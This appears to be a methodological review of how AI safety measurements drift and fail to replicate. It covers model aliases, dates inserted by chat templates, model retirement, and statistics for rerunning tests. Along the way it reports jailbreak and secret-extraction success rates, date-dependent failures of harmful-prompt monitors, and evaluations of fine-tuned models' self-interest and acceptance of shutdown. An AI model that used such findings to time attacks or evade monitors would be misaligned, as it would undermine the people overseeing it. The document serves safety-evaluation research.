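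Kirgis's team suggests several possible causes, including different system prompts, fine-tuning, tools and safety filters. Routing is another possible cause. OpenAI had begun sending sensitive ChatGPT messages to other models in September, and on October 3 it announced that they would now go to GPT-5 Instant. Some replies in the GPT-4o tests may therefore have come from GPT-5.

The scores fit this explanation fairly well. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed more negative than positive behavior in all five conspiracy conversations, but more positive than negative in three of the five that began with signs of mania or psychosis, where a router would be more likely to detect distress. A system prompt that told GPT-4o to watch for mental health crises could have had the same effect, so the scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

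API results are still the right evidence for products that developers build on the API. To make claims about what happens to ChatGPT's users, researchers need at least a sample of conversations from ChatGPT itself. Collecting such a sample is laborious, and the 28 ChatGPT conversations in this study took 560 turns of copying and pasting. The conversations also weren't fully realistic, because a model played the user. In one, the simulated user reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital while still chatting, and GPT-5 went along with the story.

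### A system prompt that changes every day

A team that avoids these problems by running a model on its own computers can still unknowingly send a different prompt each day. Many open-weight models come with a *chat template*, code that puts the user's message into the format the model expects. Some templates insert the current date into the system prompt.

Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, measured how changing the date affects the answers of six open-weight models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. They always took the most likely next token. Repeated runs with the same date and setup gave identical answers, so any difference in answers between two dates had to come from the date.

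On ordinary benchmarks, replacing one date in the prompt with another, both between 2024 and 2026, typically switched 6.6 percent of answers between right and wrong. For example, Llama 3.2 3B got an algebra question wrong when its prompt contained the date February 10, 2025, but right when the date was February 12. Overall accuracy typically moved by only 2.3 percentage points because most changes canceled out. Changing the date by a single day switched 4.3 percent of answers, about as many as changing the batch size.

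Zahran and colleagues also measured how the date affects refusals. They gave each model 100 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 100 unsafe prompts. No date from 2024 to 2026 significantly changed any model's refusal rate on either set, although 100 prompts are too few to detect small effects. Outcomes for individual prompts did change, so the team repeated the test on the same date with the prompts in a different batch order.

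| Model | Outcomes changed between two dates, in percent | Outcomes changed on the same date, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 10.2 | 8.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 14.0 | 9.0 |

SmolLM3 and gpt-oss-20B write out their reasoning before they answer, and most of their changes also occur when the date stays the same. For gpt-oss-20B, most of the 14 percent comes from prompts where the model reached a final answer on only one of the two dates. Among the prompts it answered on both dates, only 1.5 percent switched between refusal and another kind of answer.

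Jailbreaks were much more sensitive to the date. The team retested 786 jailbreak prompts that had worked on Llama 3.2 3B with April 26, 2026 as the date. All of them worked again with that date, and 79.8 percent worked with July 14, 2026. With eight other dates from 2024 to 2026, the share that worked ranged from 67.9 to 84.9 percent. More than half of the prompts failed on at least one of those eight dates, but only 2.5 percent failed on all eight.

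The team retested only prompts that had succeeded in April, so the number of successes could only fall. Prompts that failed in April might have worked in July, but nobody counted those. The result therefore doesn't show that the model was easier to jailbreak in April. Prompts can also stop working for reasons other than the date. In a pilot with 32 of the successful prompts, 9 failed when the batch size was changed from 1 to 4.

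Teams often rerun only the successful attacks from an older paper. If a fifth of those attacks no longer work, a team might conclude that the developer made the model safer, but the same weights with a new date could produce the same drop. Rerunning the failed attacks as well would show whether the overall success rate had changed.

Zahran and colleagues also tested monitors that detect harmful prompts from a model's internal activity. The monitors missed 2.4 percent of harmful prompts on the date used for their training. On the eight dates from 2024 to 2026 that disturbed the model's output most, they missed 3.7 to 4.4 percent, though they still caught nearly all the jailbreaks. After seeing the results, the team chose which of the model's layers to average, so this finding needs a new test.

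Dates far outside the normal range had larger effects. With a date in 1963, Llama 3.2 3B refused 18 percent of the harmless prompts instead of 6 percent. A researcher would be unlikely to use such a date unless a clock was set wrong.

The simple remedy is to fix the date and report it. But none of the 11 widely used evaluation packages that Zahran and colleagues checked does this by default, and none of 16 recent conference papers that used models with such templates states the date. On a commercial endpoint, the provider may add a date that researchers can neither see nor set. A date effect is still a poor explanation for the Spiral-Bench reversal, because average scores barely changed between realistic dates in these experiments.

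### Drift between different models

Some studies of "drift" compare models with openly different names. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent the same 726 adversarial prompts to four models and later to four newer ones from the same developers. Half the prompts included an image. Human raters gave the responses 82,256 harmfulness ratings.

| Developer | Earlier model | Attack success rate, in percent | Newer model | Attack success rate, in percent |
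|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 19 | GPT-5 | 27 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B | 62 | Pixtral Large | 55 |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus | 39 | Qwen Omni | 34 |

These rates come from the paper's full results because its main text gives lower, conflicting rates for GPT-4o. OpenAI's increase came entirely from prompts with images, where the rate rose from 9 to 27 percent. On text-only prompts, the rate fell from 30 to 26 percent.

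The study is good evidence that a newer model isn't automatically safer. It can't show drift behind a single name, because each comparison was between models with different names. Customers who kept requesting a fixed version of GPT-4o would not have experienced the change to GPT-5. Some of the newer models also aren't close successors to the older ones. Pixtral Large, for example, is much bigger than Pixtral 12B.

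The graders also changed, with seventeen people rating the first set of responses and twelve rating the second. A stricter second group would have made all the newer models look more harmful, which could have inflated the increases for OpenAI and Anthropic and hidden part of the improvement for Mistral and Alibaba. If the second group had also rated a sample of the earlier responses, Ford and colleagues could have measured any difference in strictness directly.

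This problem affects the ranking of developers less because each group rated all four models in its set. Anthropic had the lowest attack success rate both times, followed by OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral. The ranking therefore held up better than any of the individual values, although the gap between OpenAI and Alibaba shrank from 20 points to 7.

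## How many published studies can still be rerun

The second Spiral-Bench test was possible because its team knew which aliases the first test had used and OpenAI still served them. For many published studies, the exact model is unknown or no longer available. Several teams have counted such studies, mostly outside AI safety.

### Versions and dates in published papers

The largest count covers natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle human language. For *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) collected 74,029 papers published since 2018 from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. They used an open-weight model to list every model used in each paper, and found that 20,575 of the papers used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

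Only 14.0 percent of the 56,359 mentions of these closed models gave an exact snapshot. Another 57.7 percent gave a family name, such as "GPT-4", that the team could match to a release. The team could not match the remaining 28.3 percent to a particular release, often because the paper said only "ChatGPT".

Extraction errors are unlikely to explain why the figure is as low as 14 percent. The team checked 425 of the extracted models by hand and found 94.6 percent correct, and a second model that repeated the extraction agreed with the first 96.7 percent of the time. But the 14 percent is a share of model mentions, not papers, so a paper that compares 20 models counts more than a paper that uses one. The count also misses versions that authors gave only in their published code.

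Access dates are missing from most papers too. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a general research index for papers that test language models on tasks in medicine, law, coding, education and science. They had a language model look for test dates in the 4,757 papers whose full text they could retrieve, and told it not to count submission or publication dates. Only 877 papers, or 18.4 percent, reported when the tests took place. The full texts cover about a quarter of the relevant papers in the index, so the true share could be somewhat different.

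Papers in stricter journals report these details more often. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals, in which 50.9 percent gave the date and 96.9 percent gave the model version. The second figure is so far above 14 percent that the two teams probably defined "version" differently, with one accepting "GPT-4" and the other requiring more detail.

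A paper can also name a snapshot without establishing that its authors tested it. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) reports a small study of sycophancy in dementia care and lists `gpt-5-2025-08-07` among its models. According to a footnote, this name comes from the current settings of the project's code and isn't a claim about the exact version that answered in April 2026. A survey that counted snapshot names would still include this paper among those that identify the exact version tested.

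### What a missing version hides

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, measured how much the results of a security test can depend on the model version. They gave OpenAI models a secret key and told them to keep it confidential, then made 1,000 attempts to extract it from each snapshot. The attacks worked 4.6 percent of the time on `gpt-3.5-turbo-1106` and 16.1 percent on `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125`, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The rates for the two GPT-4 snapshots from 2023 were much closer, at 9.6 and 8.1 percent.

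Suppose a paper reports that attacks on "GPT-3.5 Turbo" succeed 5 percent of the time, and another team later gets 16 percent. If the paper gives no version or date, the second team can't tell why the results differ. The provider may have updated the model behind the name between the two tests, the teams may have used two different snapshots that never changed, or one team may have made a mistake. Only an update would be behavioral drift, so even a large mismatch of this kind is poor evidence of drift.

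If a paper gives only a model alias, the access date can often identify the version tested. For example, a paper that used the `gpt-4` alias on June 20, 2023 almost certainly tested the March version, since OpenAI had scheduled the alias to switch to a newer one a week later. This works only for changes that the provider has disclosed. The date is useful even if the paper names a fixed snapshot, because a server fault can affect a model for a few weeks, as happened to Claude in August 2025.

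If a study names the snapshot it used, a later team can check that it is testing the same version. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) describes a replication of a 2025 study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, who had used `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. The replication team requested the same snapshot and checked the model name that the API returned, so a difference between the two sets of results would be hard to blame on a version mix-up.

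### Models that are no longer served

Retirement, unlike drift, makes a rerun impossible. Researchers can usually tell why the rerun failed, unless the provider redirects the old name to another model.

Dong and colleagues compared the models used in the papers they studied with the providers' retirement dates. Of the papers that used a closed model, 7,067 (34.3 percent) used at least one that its provider had shut down by June 24, 2026. In 1,348 papers (6.6 percent), every closed model had been shut down. They write that these experiments can no longer be run through any official interface, but in most of the 7,067 papers this applies to only some of the experiments.

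In other ways the count is too low. It leaves out papers that identify their model only as "ChatGPT". If a paper specifies only "GPT-4", the count treats its model as available while OpenAI serves any model in that family, even if OpenAI has shut down the snapshot the paper used. The figures are also five months old. GPT-4 appears in 6,513 of the papers, and the shutdown date OpenAI set for it, October 23, 2026, has passed. By June, 71.6 percent of the papers had used at least one model that its provider had deprecated, so the share affected by shutdowns will keep rising even without new papers.

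In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) extracted model names from 61,077 PubMed abstracts published from 2022 to early 2026. The 50 most common models accounted for 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. In 41.6 percent of those mentions, the model was already retired when the paper was published or had a retirement date within the following two years.

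That percentage includes open-weight models, which have no retirement date, and consumer products with no published schedule. Among mentions of commercial API models alone, the figure is 53.6 percent. It may rise, because Wolfrath and colleagues found no retirement date for GPT-4o, which appears in about 1,300 of the papers.

The survey's main weakness is that the team read only abstracts. Authors often give the exact model version only in the methods section, so the survey can't show how many papers reported it. The team also excluded bare names such as "ChatGPT", which removed many of the studies that would be hardest to rerun.

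In 256 mentions, or 2.9 percent, the model was no longer available by the time the paper came out. For Claude Sonnet 3.5 the share was a third, with 57 of 172 papers appearing after Anthropic had retired the model. Reviewers who saw those papers late in the process could not have checked the results themselves.

Retirement can come even faster on services that host other companies' models. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) tested how consistently eight open-weight models on a single commercial host identified the structure of a prompt. He finished on June 11, 2026, and the host withdrew four of the eight models on July 15. When he checked again in August, ten of the fifteen models named anywhere in the study were gone.

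Sarkar concludes that nobody can re-examine half of his ranking. This is true of the endpoints he used, but anyone with suitable hardware can still run an open-weight model if its weights remain available for download. A different serving stack might change the result, and Sarkar notes that he couldn't verify which weights produced his original results. One host's decisions also don't show how quickly others withdraw models.

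Retiring a model can make an old error impossible to diagnose. In Sarkar's study, one DeepSeek model had never returned a usable answer, and an earlier version of the paper called it structurally inaccessible. Sarkar later found that his program stopped waiting after 60 seconds, which may have been too short for a model that reasons at length. He withdrew the claim but couldn't test the new explanation because the model had been retired. He could still recheck much of the rest of the study because he had saved 293 raw outputs.

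### Trying to rerun the studies

Counting model names and shutdown dates gives only an upper limit on how many studies can be rerun. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to rerun studies in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*. They collected 85 papers from two 2024 software-engineering conferences. They found 78 through a keyword search of one conference, and the other seven were papers from the second that had earned a badge for sharing their code or data.

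OpenAI's models appeared in 69 of the 85 papers. Of those 69, 18 seemed to come with complete, working code and data, but only five of the 18 were usable. The team ran each of the five studies up to 30 times, or until that study's runs had cost $500, and checked whether the published values fell within the range that covered 95 percent of the new results. They partly reproduced two of the five studies and fully reproduced none.

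| Task in the original study | Model version given | Published values within the new range |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code between programming languages | None | 0 of 2 |
| Summarizing code | None | None |
| Writing search patterns | June 2023 version | 5 of 26 |
| Finding security flaws | None | About two-thirds |
| Parsing log files | A fixed version | 25 of 32 |

Model changes can't explain most of the failures to rerun these studies. Of the 85 papers, 35 came with no code or data and another 15 with too little to recover. Among the 18 promising studies, missing files and incompatible software were the most common obstacles, while retired models affected five. In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) examined 640 papers by hand and also found persistent gaps in code, documentation and version details.

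The partial successes are weaker evidence than they seem. In the study of security flaws, one precision score ranged from 50 to 82 percent across the 30 runs, so a wide range of published values would have counted as reproduced. The log-parsing study, which had fixed its model version, gave much steadier results, but with only five studies the connection may be a coincidence. Angermeir and colleagues had also hoped to check OpenAI's promise that fixed versions stay stable, but too few studies had used one.

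The code-translation study had the largest mismatch. It reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9 percent of Python programs correctly, but the reruns averaged about 52 percent. The paper didn't give a model version, so the second team chose `gpt-4-0613`, the June version. The first team may have used the March version. The second team also had to build its own setup for running programs in five languages, and a small difference there could make correct code fail. So could the backquotes that the June version put around its code. Any of these could have lowered the score without a silent update.

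### How far this applies to AI safety papers

No survey has yet counted how many AI safety papers name the exact model version they used, or how many rely on models that have since been retired. The closest survey, in *Chasing Shadows*, covers 72 papers presented at leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 24 concern the security of language models and 14 the safety of generative AI. The rest use language models for tasks such as finding bugs.

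Two reviewers read each of the 72 papers and judged that 53, or 73.6 percent, gave too little detail to identify the models. Another nine had the same problem for some of their models. None of the papers discussed the problem. Evertz and colleagues don't report this result by topic, but at least 19 of the 38 papers on security and safety must be among the 53, because only 34 papers were on other topics. The true number is probably higher. The totals don't imply a minimum for the 14 safety papers alone.

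A paper failed the standard if it omitted any one of several details, including how far the researchers had quantized an open-weight model. Some of the 53 papers may therefore have named the right model but left out a setting. The percentage isn't comparable with the 14 percent for natural language processing, because that figure concerns only the names of closed models.

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) reports that only 39 percent of 31 safety benchmarks had code that ran without changes, which would prevent some reruns even if every model were still available. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes auditing at least 30 alignment papers. In its pilot, one person read ten papers, which is too few to estimate a rate.

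The findings on retirement apply to safety research better than the findings on reporting do. When OpenAI shuts down GPT-4, researchers can no longer rerun jailbreak studies that used it, just as they can't rerun medical studies that did. But safety research differs in how often it depends on closed models. Research on a model's internal workings needs the weights, so it mostly uses open-weight models and is less exposed to retirements. Studies of jailbreaks and sycophancy often test commercial chatbots because the public uses them, and these studies are probably at least as exposed as the papers in these surveys.

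The gap between leading medical journals and other venues suggests that reporting habits vary between fields. The surveys leave out much of the safety literature, including company reports and blog posts, which don't go through conference or journal review. Omitting the model version is a bigger problem in a jailbreak study than in many others, because providers train their models to resist published attacks. If a second team finds that an attack no longer works, readers need to know whether the team tested an updated version of the same model or a different model.

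## How to rerun a published safety measurement

Suppose a team publishes a safety test in March. The team sent 200 harmful prompts to a commercial model's alias, and a judge labeled 40 of the answers (20 percent) harmful. In September, a second team sends the same prompts to the same alias and gets 24 harmful answers (12 percent). The provider may have made the model safer, the judge may have become more lenient, the second team may have made a mistake, or the gap may be chance.

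The measured drop is 8 points, and the interval formula used earlier for the GPT-4 comparison gives a range of 1 to 15 points for the true gap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The second team has to vary one part of the test at a time to find out which part changed.

### Reconstructing the original test

A team rerunning a measurement first needs the exact model name, dates, settings and judge used in the original. Most papers don't give these details, but the team can look for them in the project's code and logs or ask the authors.

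The service used to reach the model also matters. Dong and colleagues point out that a provider's own API, a cloud company and a reseller can offer the same model in different versions or with different default settings. They also note that no major venue's checklist asks authors which service they used. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, for example, the API conversations went through OpenRouter, not directly to OpenAI. Anyone who repeats that test through OpenAI's own API will have to rule out the change of service as a cause of any difference in results.

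The script can also change the result, for example by counting a blocked request as a safe answer or dropping answers that run past the length limit. If the provider has withdrawn a setting such as temperature, the team can't recreate the original conditions and should report that with the new result.

*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends starting with small runs and reading the model's answers before paying for a full run. The guide is mainly about capability tests and doesn't cover safeguard tests, but this advice applies equally well to them.

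### Running today's model twice

The second team then runs a null test, repeating the whole test with the same model and judge, so any difference between the two runs should be noise. Suppose the repeat gives 26 harmful answers instead of 24. The totals are close, but the labels differ on 12 prompts, with 7 changing from harmless to harmful and 5 changing the other way.

Without repeat runs, it is easy to mistake noise for a finding. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Two runs on one afternoon may still miss noise that varies from day to day. Spreading the runs over several days captures more of that noise, but the provider could update the model between runs.

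### Rescoring the old answers

If the first team released its answers, the second can have today's judge score them again. Let $h(a, J)$ be the share of answers $a$ that judge $J$ labels harmful, with $J_1$ for the judge in March and $J_2$ for the judge in September. The gap then splits into two parts:

$$h(\text{old}, J_1) - h(\text{new}, J_2) = \left[h(\text{old}, J_1) - h(\text{old}, J_2)\right] + \left[h(\text{old}, J_2) - h(\text{new}, J_2)\right]$$

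The first bracket compares two judges on the same text, so a change in the model can't affect it. The second compares old and new answers under the same judge. Suppose today's judge labels 30 of the old answers harmful.

| | Judged in March | Judged in September |
|---|---|---|
| March answers | 40 (20 percent) | 30 (15 percent) |
| September answers | Unknown | 24 (12 percent) |

Of the 8 points of apparent improvement in safety, 5 come from a more lenient judge. The other 3 have an interval of about plus or minus 7, so the team can't tell them from noise.

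The judge's scoring may have changed by a different amount on the newer answers, which could be longer or worded differently. If the provider still serves the March judge as a fixed version, the team can check this by using it to score the newer answers, which fills in the unknown cell.

The same total can also result from a consistent shift in a judge's labels or from erratic labeling. Suppose today's judge moved 10 old answers out of the harmful group and none into it. Chance is a poor explanation, because 10 random changes would all go the same way only about once in 500 tries. Moving 20 out and 10 in would give the same total, but a judge with no overall shift would produce an imbalance at least that large about one time in ten. Scoring the old answers twice with today's judge shows how much its labels vary. This takes a modest number of calls, and Zhang and Yang needed only about 200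 to classify how a new judge differed from the old one.

A judge model's scoring can change within a day. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of how quantization affects bias in language models, researchers rescored 150 stored answers the day after first scoring them. A Gemini judge moved 24 of 75 answers out of the category "endorse" and none in, although the researchers had changed nothing themselves. A Claude judge moved none out. Gemini's "endorse" rate fell from 12.5 to 8.5 percent on one other set of answers and rose from 18.9 to 20.4 percent on another, so no single correction would have worked. The researchers made Claude their main judge, turned off automatic updates for the Gemini software, and rescored the affected comparisons in a single session.

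The second team can shuffle the old and new answers together before scoring them, so that a change partway through scoring affects both sets alike. If the old answers aren't available, the team can't split the 8 points and can report only that the procedure as a whole now gives a different number.

Rescoring shows that the judge changed, but not which version is right. To determine that, people have to grade a sample of the answers, including some on which the two versions disagree. Guo recommends checking any cutoff score against current human decisions each time the judge's version changes.

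### Pairing answers by prompt

The 7-point margin comes from a formula that assumes the March and September answers came from unrelated sets of prompts. But both teams used the same 200 prompts, some of which draw harmful answers much more often than others. Comparing the two answers to each prompt removes much of that variation.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method for comparing any two models on the same questions. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two scores on prompt $i$, and $\bar{d}$ the average difference over $n$ prompts. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the error due to chance, is

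$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar{d})^2}$$

Suppose today's judge labels both answers harmful on 20 prompts, only the March answer on 10, and only the September answer on 4. The totals are still 30 and 24. The difference is 3 points, with a standard error of 1.9 points and a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 3.7 points. Pairing has nearly halved the uncertainty without adding prompts, but the interval still includes zero. The 14 labels that changed between March and September are also barely more than the 12 that changed between two runs of today's model.

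Running each prompt several times helps too, but less than it seems to. Suppose the team runs all 200 prompts ten times and 12 percent of the 2,000 answers are harmful. In the extreme case, the same 24 prompts draw a harmful answer every time and the others never do. The extra 1,800 answers then add no information about other harmful prompts, so the margin of error is still 4.5 points, as with a single run. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent would wrongly give a margin of 1.4 points.

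Miller's solution is to average the scores for each prompt and calculate the standard error from the 200 averages. With $K$ answers per prompt, the variance of the overall score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{E[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

where $\text{Var}(x)$ is the variation between prompts and $E[\sigma^2]$ is the average variation among answers to the same prompt. Repeating prompts reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it in half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

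Prompts aren't independent if they are translations or paraphrases of one another, or questions about the same passage of text. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one, which treats the questions as independent.

He also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Lowering it changes the behavior under study and can increase the variation between prompts, because a model that gave a harmful answer to a given prompt 60 percent of the time may now give one every time.

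If the team wants to know only about these 200 prompts, repeated answers are much more useful, because the choice of prompts is no longer a source of error. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate a separate probability for each prompt and send extra requests where they reduce the uncertainty most. On a test of conversation, their method needed less than half as many answers as uniform sampling. It had little advantage on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, because GPT-4o mini responded to nearly all of them the same way. Repeated runs still identified prompts that the model seldom refused, which an average refusal rate would hide.

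For more complicated designs, NIST, the US standards agency, used a statistical model that estimates the sources of variation together. NIST tested this approach on three benchmarks and 22 models served through APIs.

### Testing the procedure on an unchanged model

A mistake in the second team's script could also have affected the result. To check, the team can run an open-weight model that the first team tested, using the same weights on hardware it controls. If today's judge labels 62 of that model's stored March answers and 60 of its new ones as harmful, the prompts and script are probably working as they did in March. If it labels only 35 of the new answers as harmful, the team would need to find the error in its procedure before drawing any conclusion about the commercial model.

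Using an open-weight model as a control can't reveal an error in code that handles only the commercial endpoint, and the model's results may vary with the machine. Kaplan found that an unmodified model's score differed by up to about 3 points between server instances. The International Network warns that quantization, software bugs and a wrong chat template can degrade a model that researchers run themselves. If the template inserts the date, the team should set it to the date of the original test.

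If the first team didn't test an open-weight model, the second team has no earlier open-weight result to reproduce. It can still test an open-weight model so that a third team has a result to compare against.

### Looking for a dated cause

If a clear difference remains after these checks, the second team can look through release notes, status pages and published monitoring for a change between March and September. A matching date makes that change a more plausible explanation, but only weakly when updates are frequent. In the summer and fall of 2026, for example, any two tests of `chat-latest` more than about two months apart would have had an OpenAI update between them. An empty changelog is also weak evidence that nothing changed, because the provider may not have announced the update.

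The best evidence is a direct comparison. If the provider still serves both versions under separate names, the team can run them side by side with the same judge, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-4.

### Kaplan's calibrated test

A rerun that finds no clear difference may have missed a real one. In October 2026, Kaplan published a method for working out how large a change a test could miss, based on how laboratories calibrate scales. A technician checks that a scale gives the same reading twice for the same object and the right reading for a known weight, then states the smallest difference the scale can detect.

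Kaplan tested two small open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. Thirty questions tested self-interest, meaning whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its task needed. Another 30 tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question came in six wordings. Kaplan added 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and had another language model label the replies as aligned or not.

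For the null test, Kaplan ran every combination of model and settings twice. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points. The 95 percent interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan used known amounts of harmful training data in place of known weights. He fine-tuned copies of the models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that were subtly harmful. He compared each copy with one trained only on correct answers, because fine-tuning can change a model even when the data are harmless. Training Llama on correct answers alone reduced its refusals of harmful requests by 19 points.

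The table shows how the share of aligned answers on self-interest changed, in percentage points, compared with the copy trained on correct answers.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 0.0 | −4.7 | Not tested |
| 50 percent | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not tested |
| 75 percent | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90 percent | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
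| 100 percent | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At 75 percent, a test with reasoning on would have shown no problem with Qwen, but with reasoning off, the same weights gave aligned answers 30 percentage points less often. In a separate experiment, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the shift, reducing the drop at 75 percent from 21 points to 5.

The model doesn't seem to have been concealing bad intentions. Misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer made up less than 2 percent of the replies Kaplan checked. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also let the model's original safety training take effect. Kaplan didn't test either explanation directly.

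The reasoning setting is therefore part of the measurement in a rerun. If a provider shortens a model's reasoning, as OpenAI accidentally did with GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026, the model could begin to show tendencies that earlier tests missed. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off where the endpoint allows it.

He also reports two numbers with each result. One is the *minimum detectable drift*, the smallest true change that the test would detect 80 percent of the time, which equals 2.8 standard errors. In the comparisons he lists, it was about 3 points for Qwen's self-interest with reasoning on, and 11 to 23 points for the 35 harmful requests. Finding no change on so few requests therefore rules out only large changes.

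The *equivalence bound* is the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the whole 90 percent interval. For Qwen at 75 percent with reasoning on, that interval ran from −2.9 to 0.9 points, so the bound is 2.9 points in either direction. It applies only to the answers in that setting, not to the weights, which had clearly changed.

In the invented rerun, the paired standard error of 1.9 points gives a minimum detectable drift of about 5 points. The 90 percent interval runs from roughly 0 to 6, so the team can claim only that any change is probably no larger than 6 points, not that the model is unchanged. Detecting a true change of 3 points would take about 600 similar prompts. Adding prompts would probably help more than improving the judge, since the judge caused only 2 to 16 percent of the noise in Kaplan's comparisons.

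Kaplan's results may not carry over to large commercial models, and he didn't test any provider's updates. Outsiders usually can't train a closed model on chosen amounts of bad data, but they can imitate the effect by replacing a fixed share of the model's stored answers with answers from a less safe model and checking whether their test detects the difference.

### What each outcome permits

If a rerun on an alias gives a different result, and the checks rule out the judge and the procedure as causes, the team can say the published figure no longer describes the model the alias serves. But it can't say the original figure was wrong, because the provider never promised to keep the same model behind the alias. Evidence of an error in the original has to come from the original test, for example from stored answers that people grade very differently from the published labels.

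A different result on a dated snapshot is more serious. The provider may have changed the weights or the serving stack, or one of the teams may have made a mistake, so the open-weight control is especially useful here.

A matching result doesn't prove that the model is unchanged. If the September team had counted 38 harmful answers, the difference of 1 point would have had a margin of error of about 8 points, which is wide enough to hide the whole drop in the example. A stricter judge can also hide an improvement in the model's safety. Even a precise match in the average can hide changes in individual answers. GPT-3.5, for example, changed more than a quarter of its medical exam answers but kept nearly the same score.

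### Is safety benchmarking "practically for naught"?

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports a reversal in `gpt-5-chat-latest` and concludes from it that all the attention to benchmarking models for safety and policy is "practically for naught". Its reason is that the system a company deploys the next day can differ dramatically from the one researchers tested, even under the same name and version.

Model rankings may hold even when scores change, and some evidence supports this. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) reports that changing the mix of test questions affected models' rankings less than their absolute scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a toxicity leaderboard, the least toxic models stayed near the top.

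But rankings can be fragile. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that when one standard scoring procedure was applied to several cybersecurity benchmarks, the new order of models on two of them bore almost no resemblance to the original. A more basic problem is that a provider's update may affect only one model in a comparison, whereas a new judge or a new mix of questions affects them all. The updated model's rank can then change, as GPT-4's did when it went from answering far more sensitive questions than GPT-3.5 to answering slightly fewer.

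Anyone can rescore stored answers, have people grade them, or look for mistakes in the original count, even after the provider retires the model. This preserves the result as a record of what the model did in March, but it doesn't help a regulator who needs to know what the model does today.

The claim is also too broad for its evidence. The same comparison found almost no change in `chatgpt-4o-latest`, and neither model name referred to a dated snapshot. The reversal was discovered only because someone ran the benchmark in August and someone else reran it in October. The team itself calls for more audits, and for endpoints that match the chat product as closely as possible. Its warning is fair if a regulator treats one old score for an alias as certification, but drift makes it more necessary to repeat measurements.

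### What to record and release

Standards for reporting are still new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's early 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent practices for reproducible tests as "only beginning to emerge". The table combines recommendations from several sources with lessons from the cases above.

| What to record or release | Reason |
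|---|---|
| The model name requested and the name the API returned | Shows whether two teams tested different versions |
| The access route, such as the provider's API, a cloud company or a reseller | The same model may have different versions or defaults on each |
| The date and time of each request | Lets others match results to updates and faults, and split the data if needed |
| All settings, including system prompt, reasoning, length limit and any date in the prompt | Each can change the answers without a change in the weights |
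| Every prompt, including attacks that failed | Rerunning only successful attacks can make a model look safer than before |
| The full text of every answer, refusal and error message | Others can't rescore answers they don't have |
| The judge's version, instructions, raw output and scoring date | Lets others detect a change in the judge |
| A sample of answers graded by people | Helps show which of two judges is more accurate |
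| A second run from the same period | Nobody can measure the original noise once the model has changed |
| Results from an open-weight model, with the exact weights used | Gives later teams a control |
| The exact version of the code | Separates a change in the script from a change in the model |
| The model's announced retirement date, and when the authors checked it | Tells others how long they have to attempt a rerun |
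| The number of requests and their cost | Helps others budget for a rerun |

Dong and colleagues ask authors to plan for the model's retirement by releasing its raw outputs, naming an open-weight substitute with a baseline result, or stating that exact replication will become impossible. They want reviewers to treat these as reporting requirements, not as grounds for rejection, because a demanding checklist could exclude researchers with little money.

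The judge's raw output matters because software has to turn it into a score. Yang and colleagues found that when several judges debated an answer, their decisions could shift a lot. Without a log of how the software read each verdict and handled the ones it couldn't read, nobody could tell whether the debate had caused the shift.

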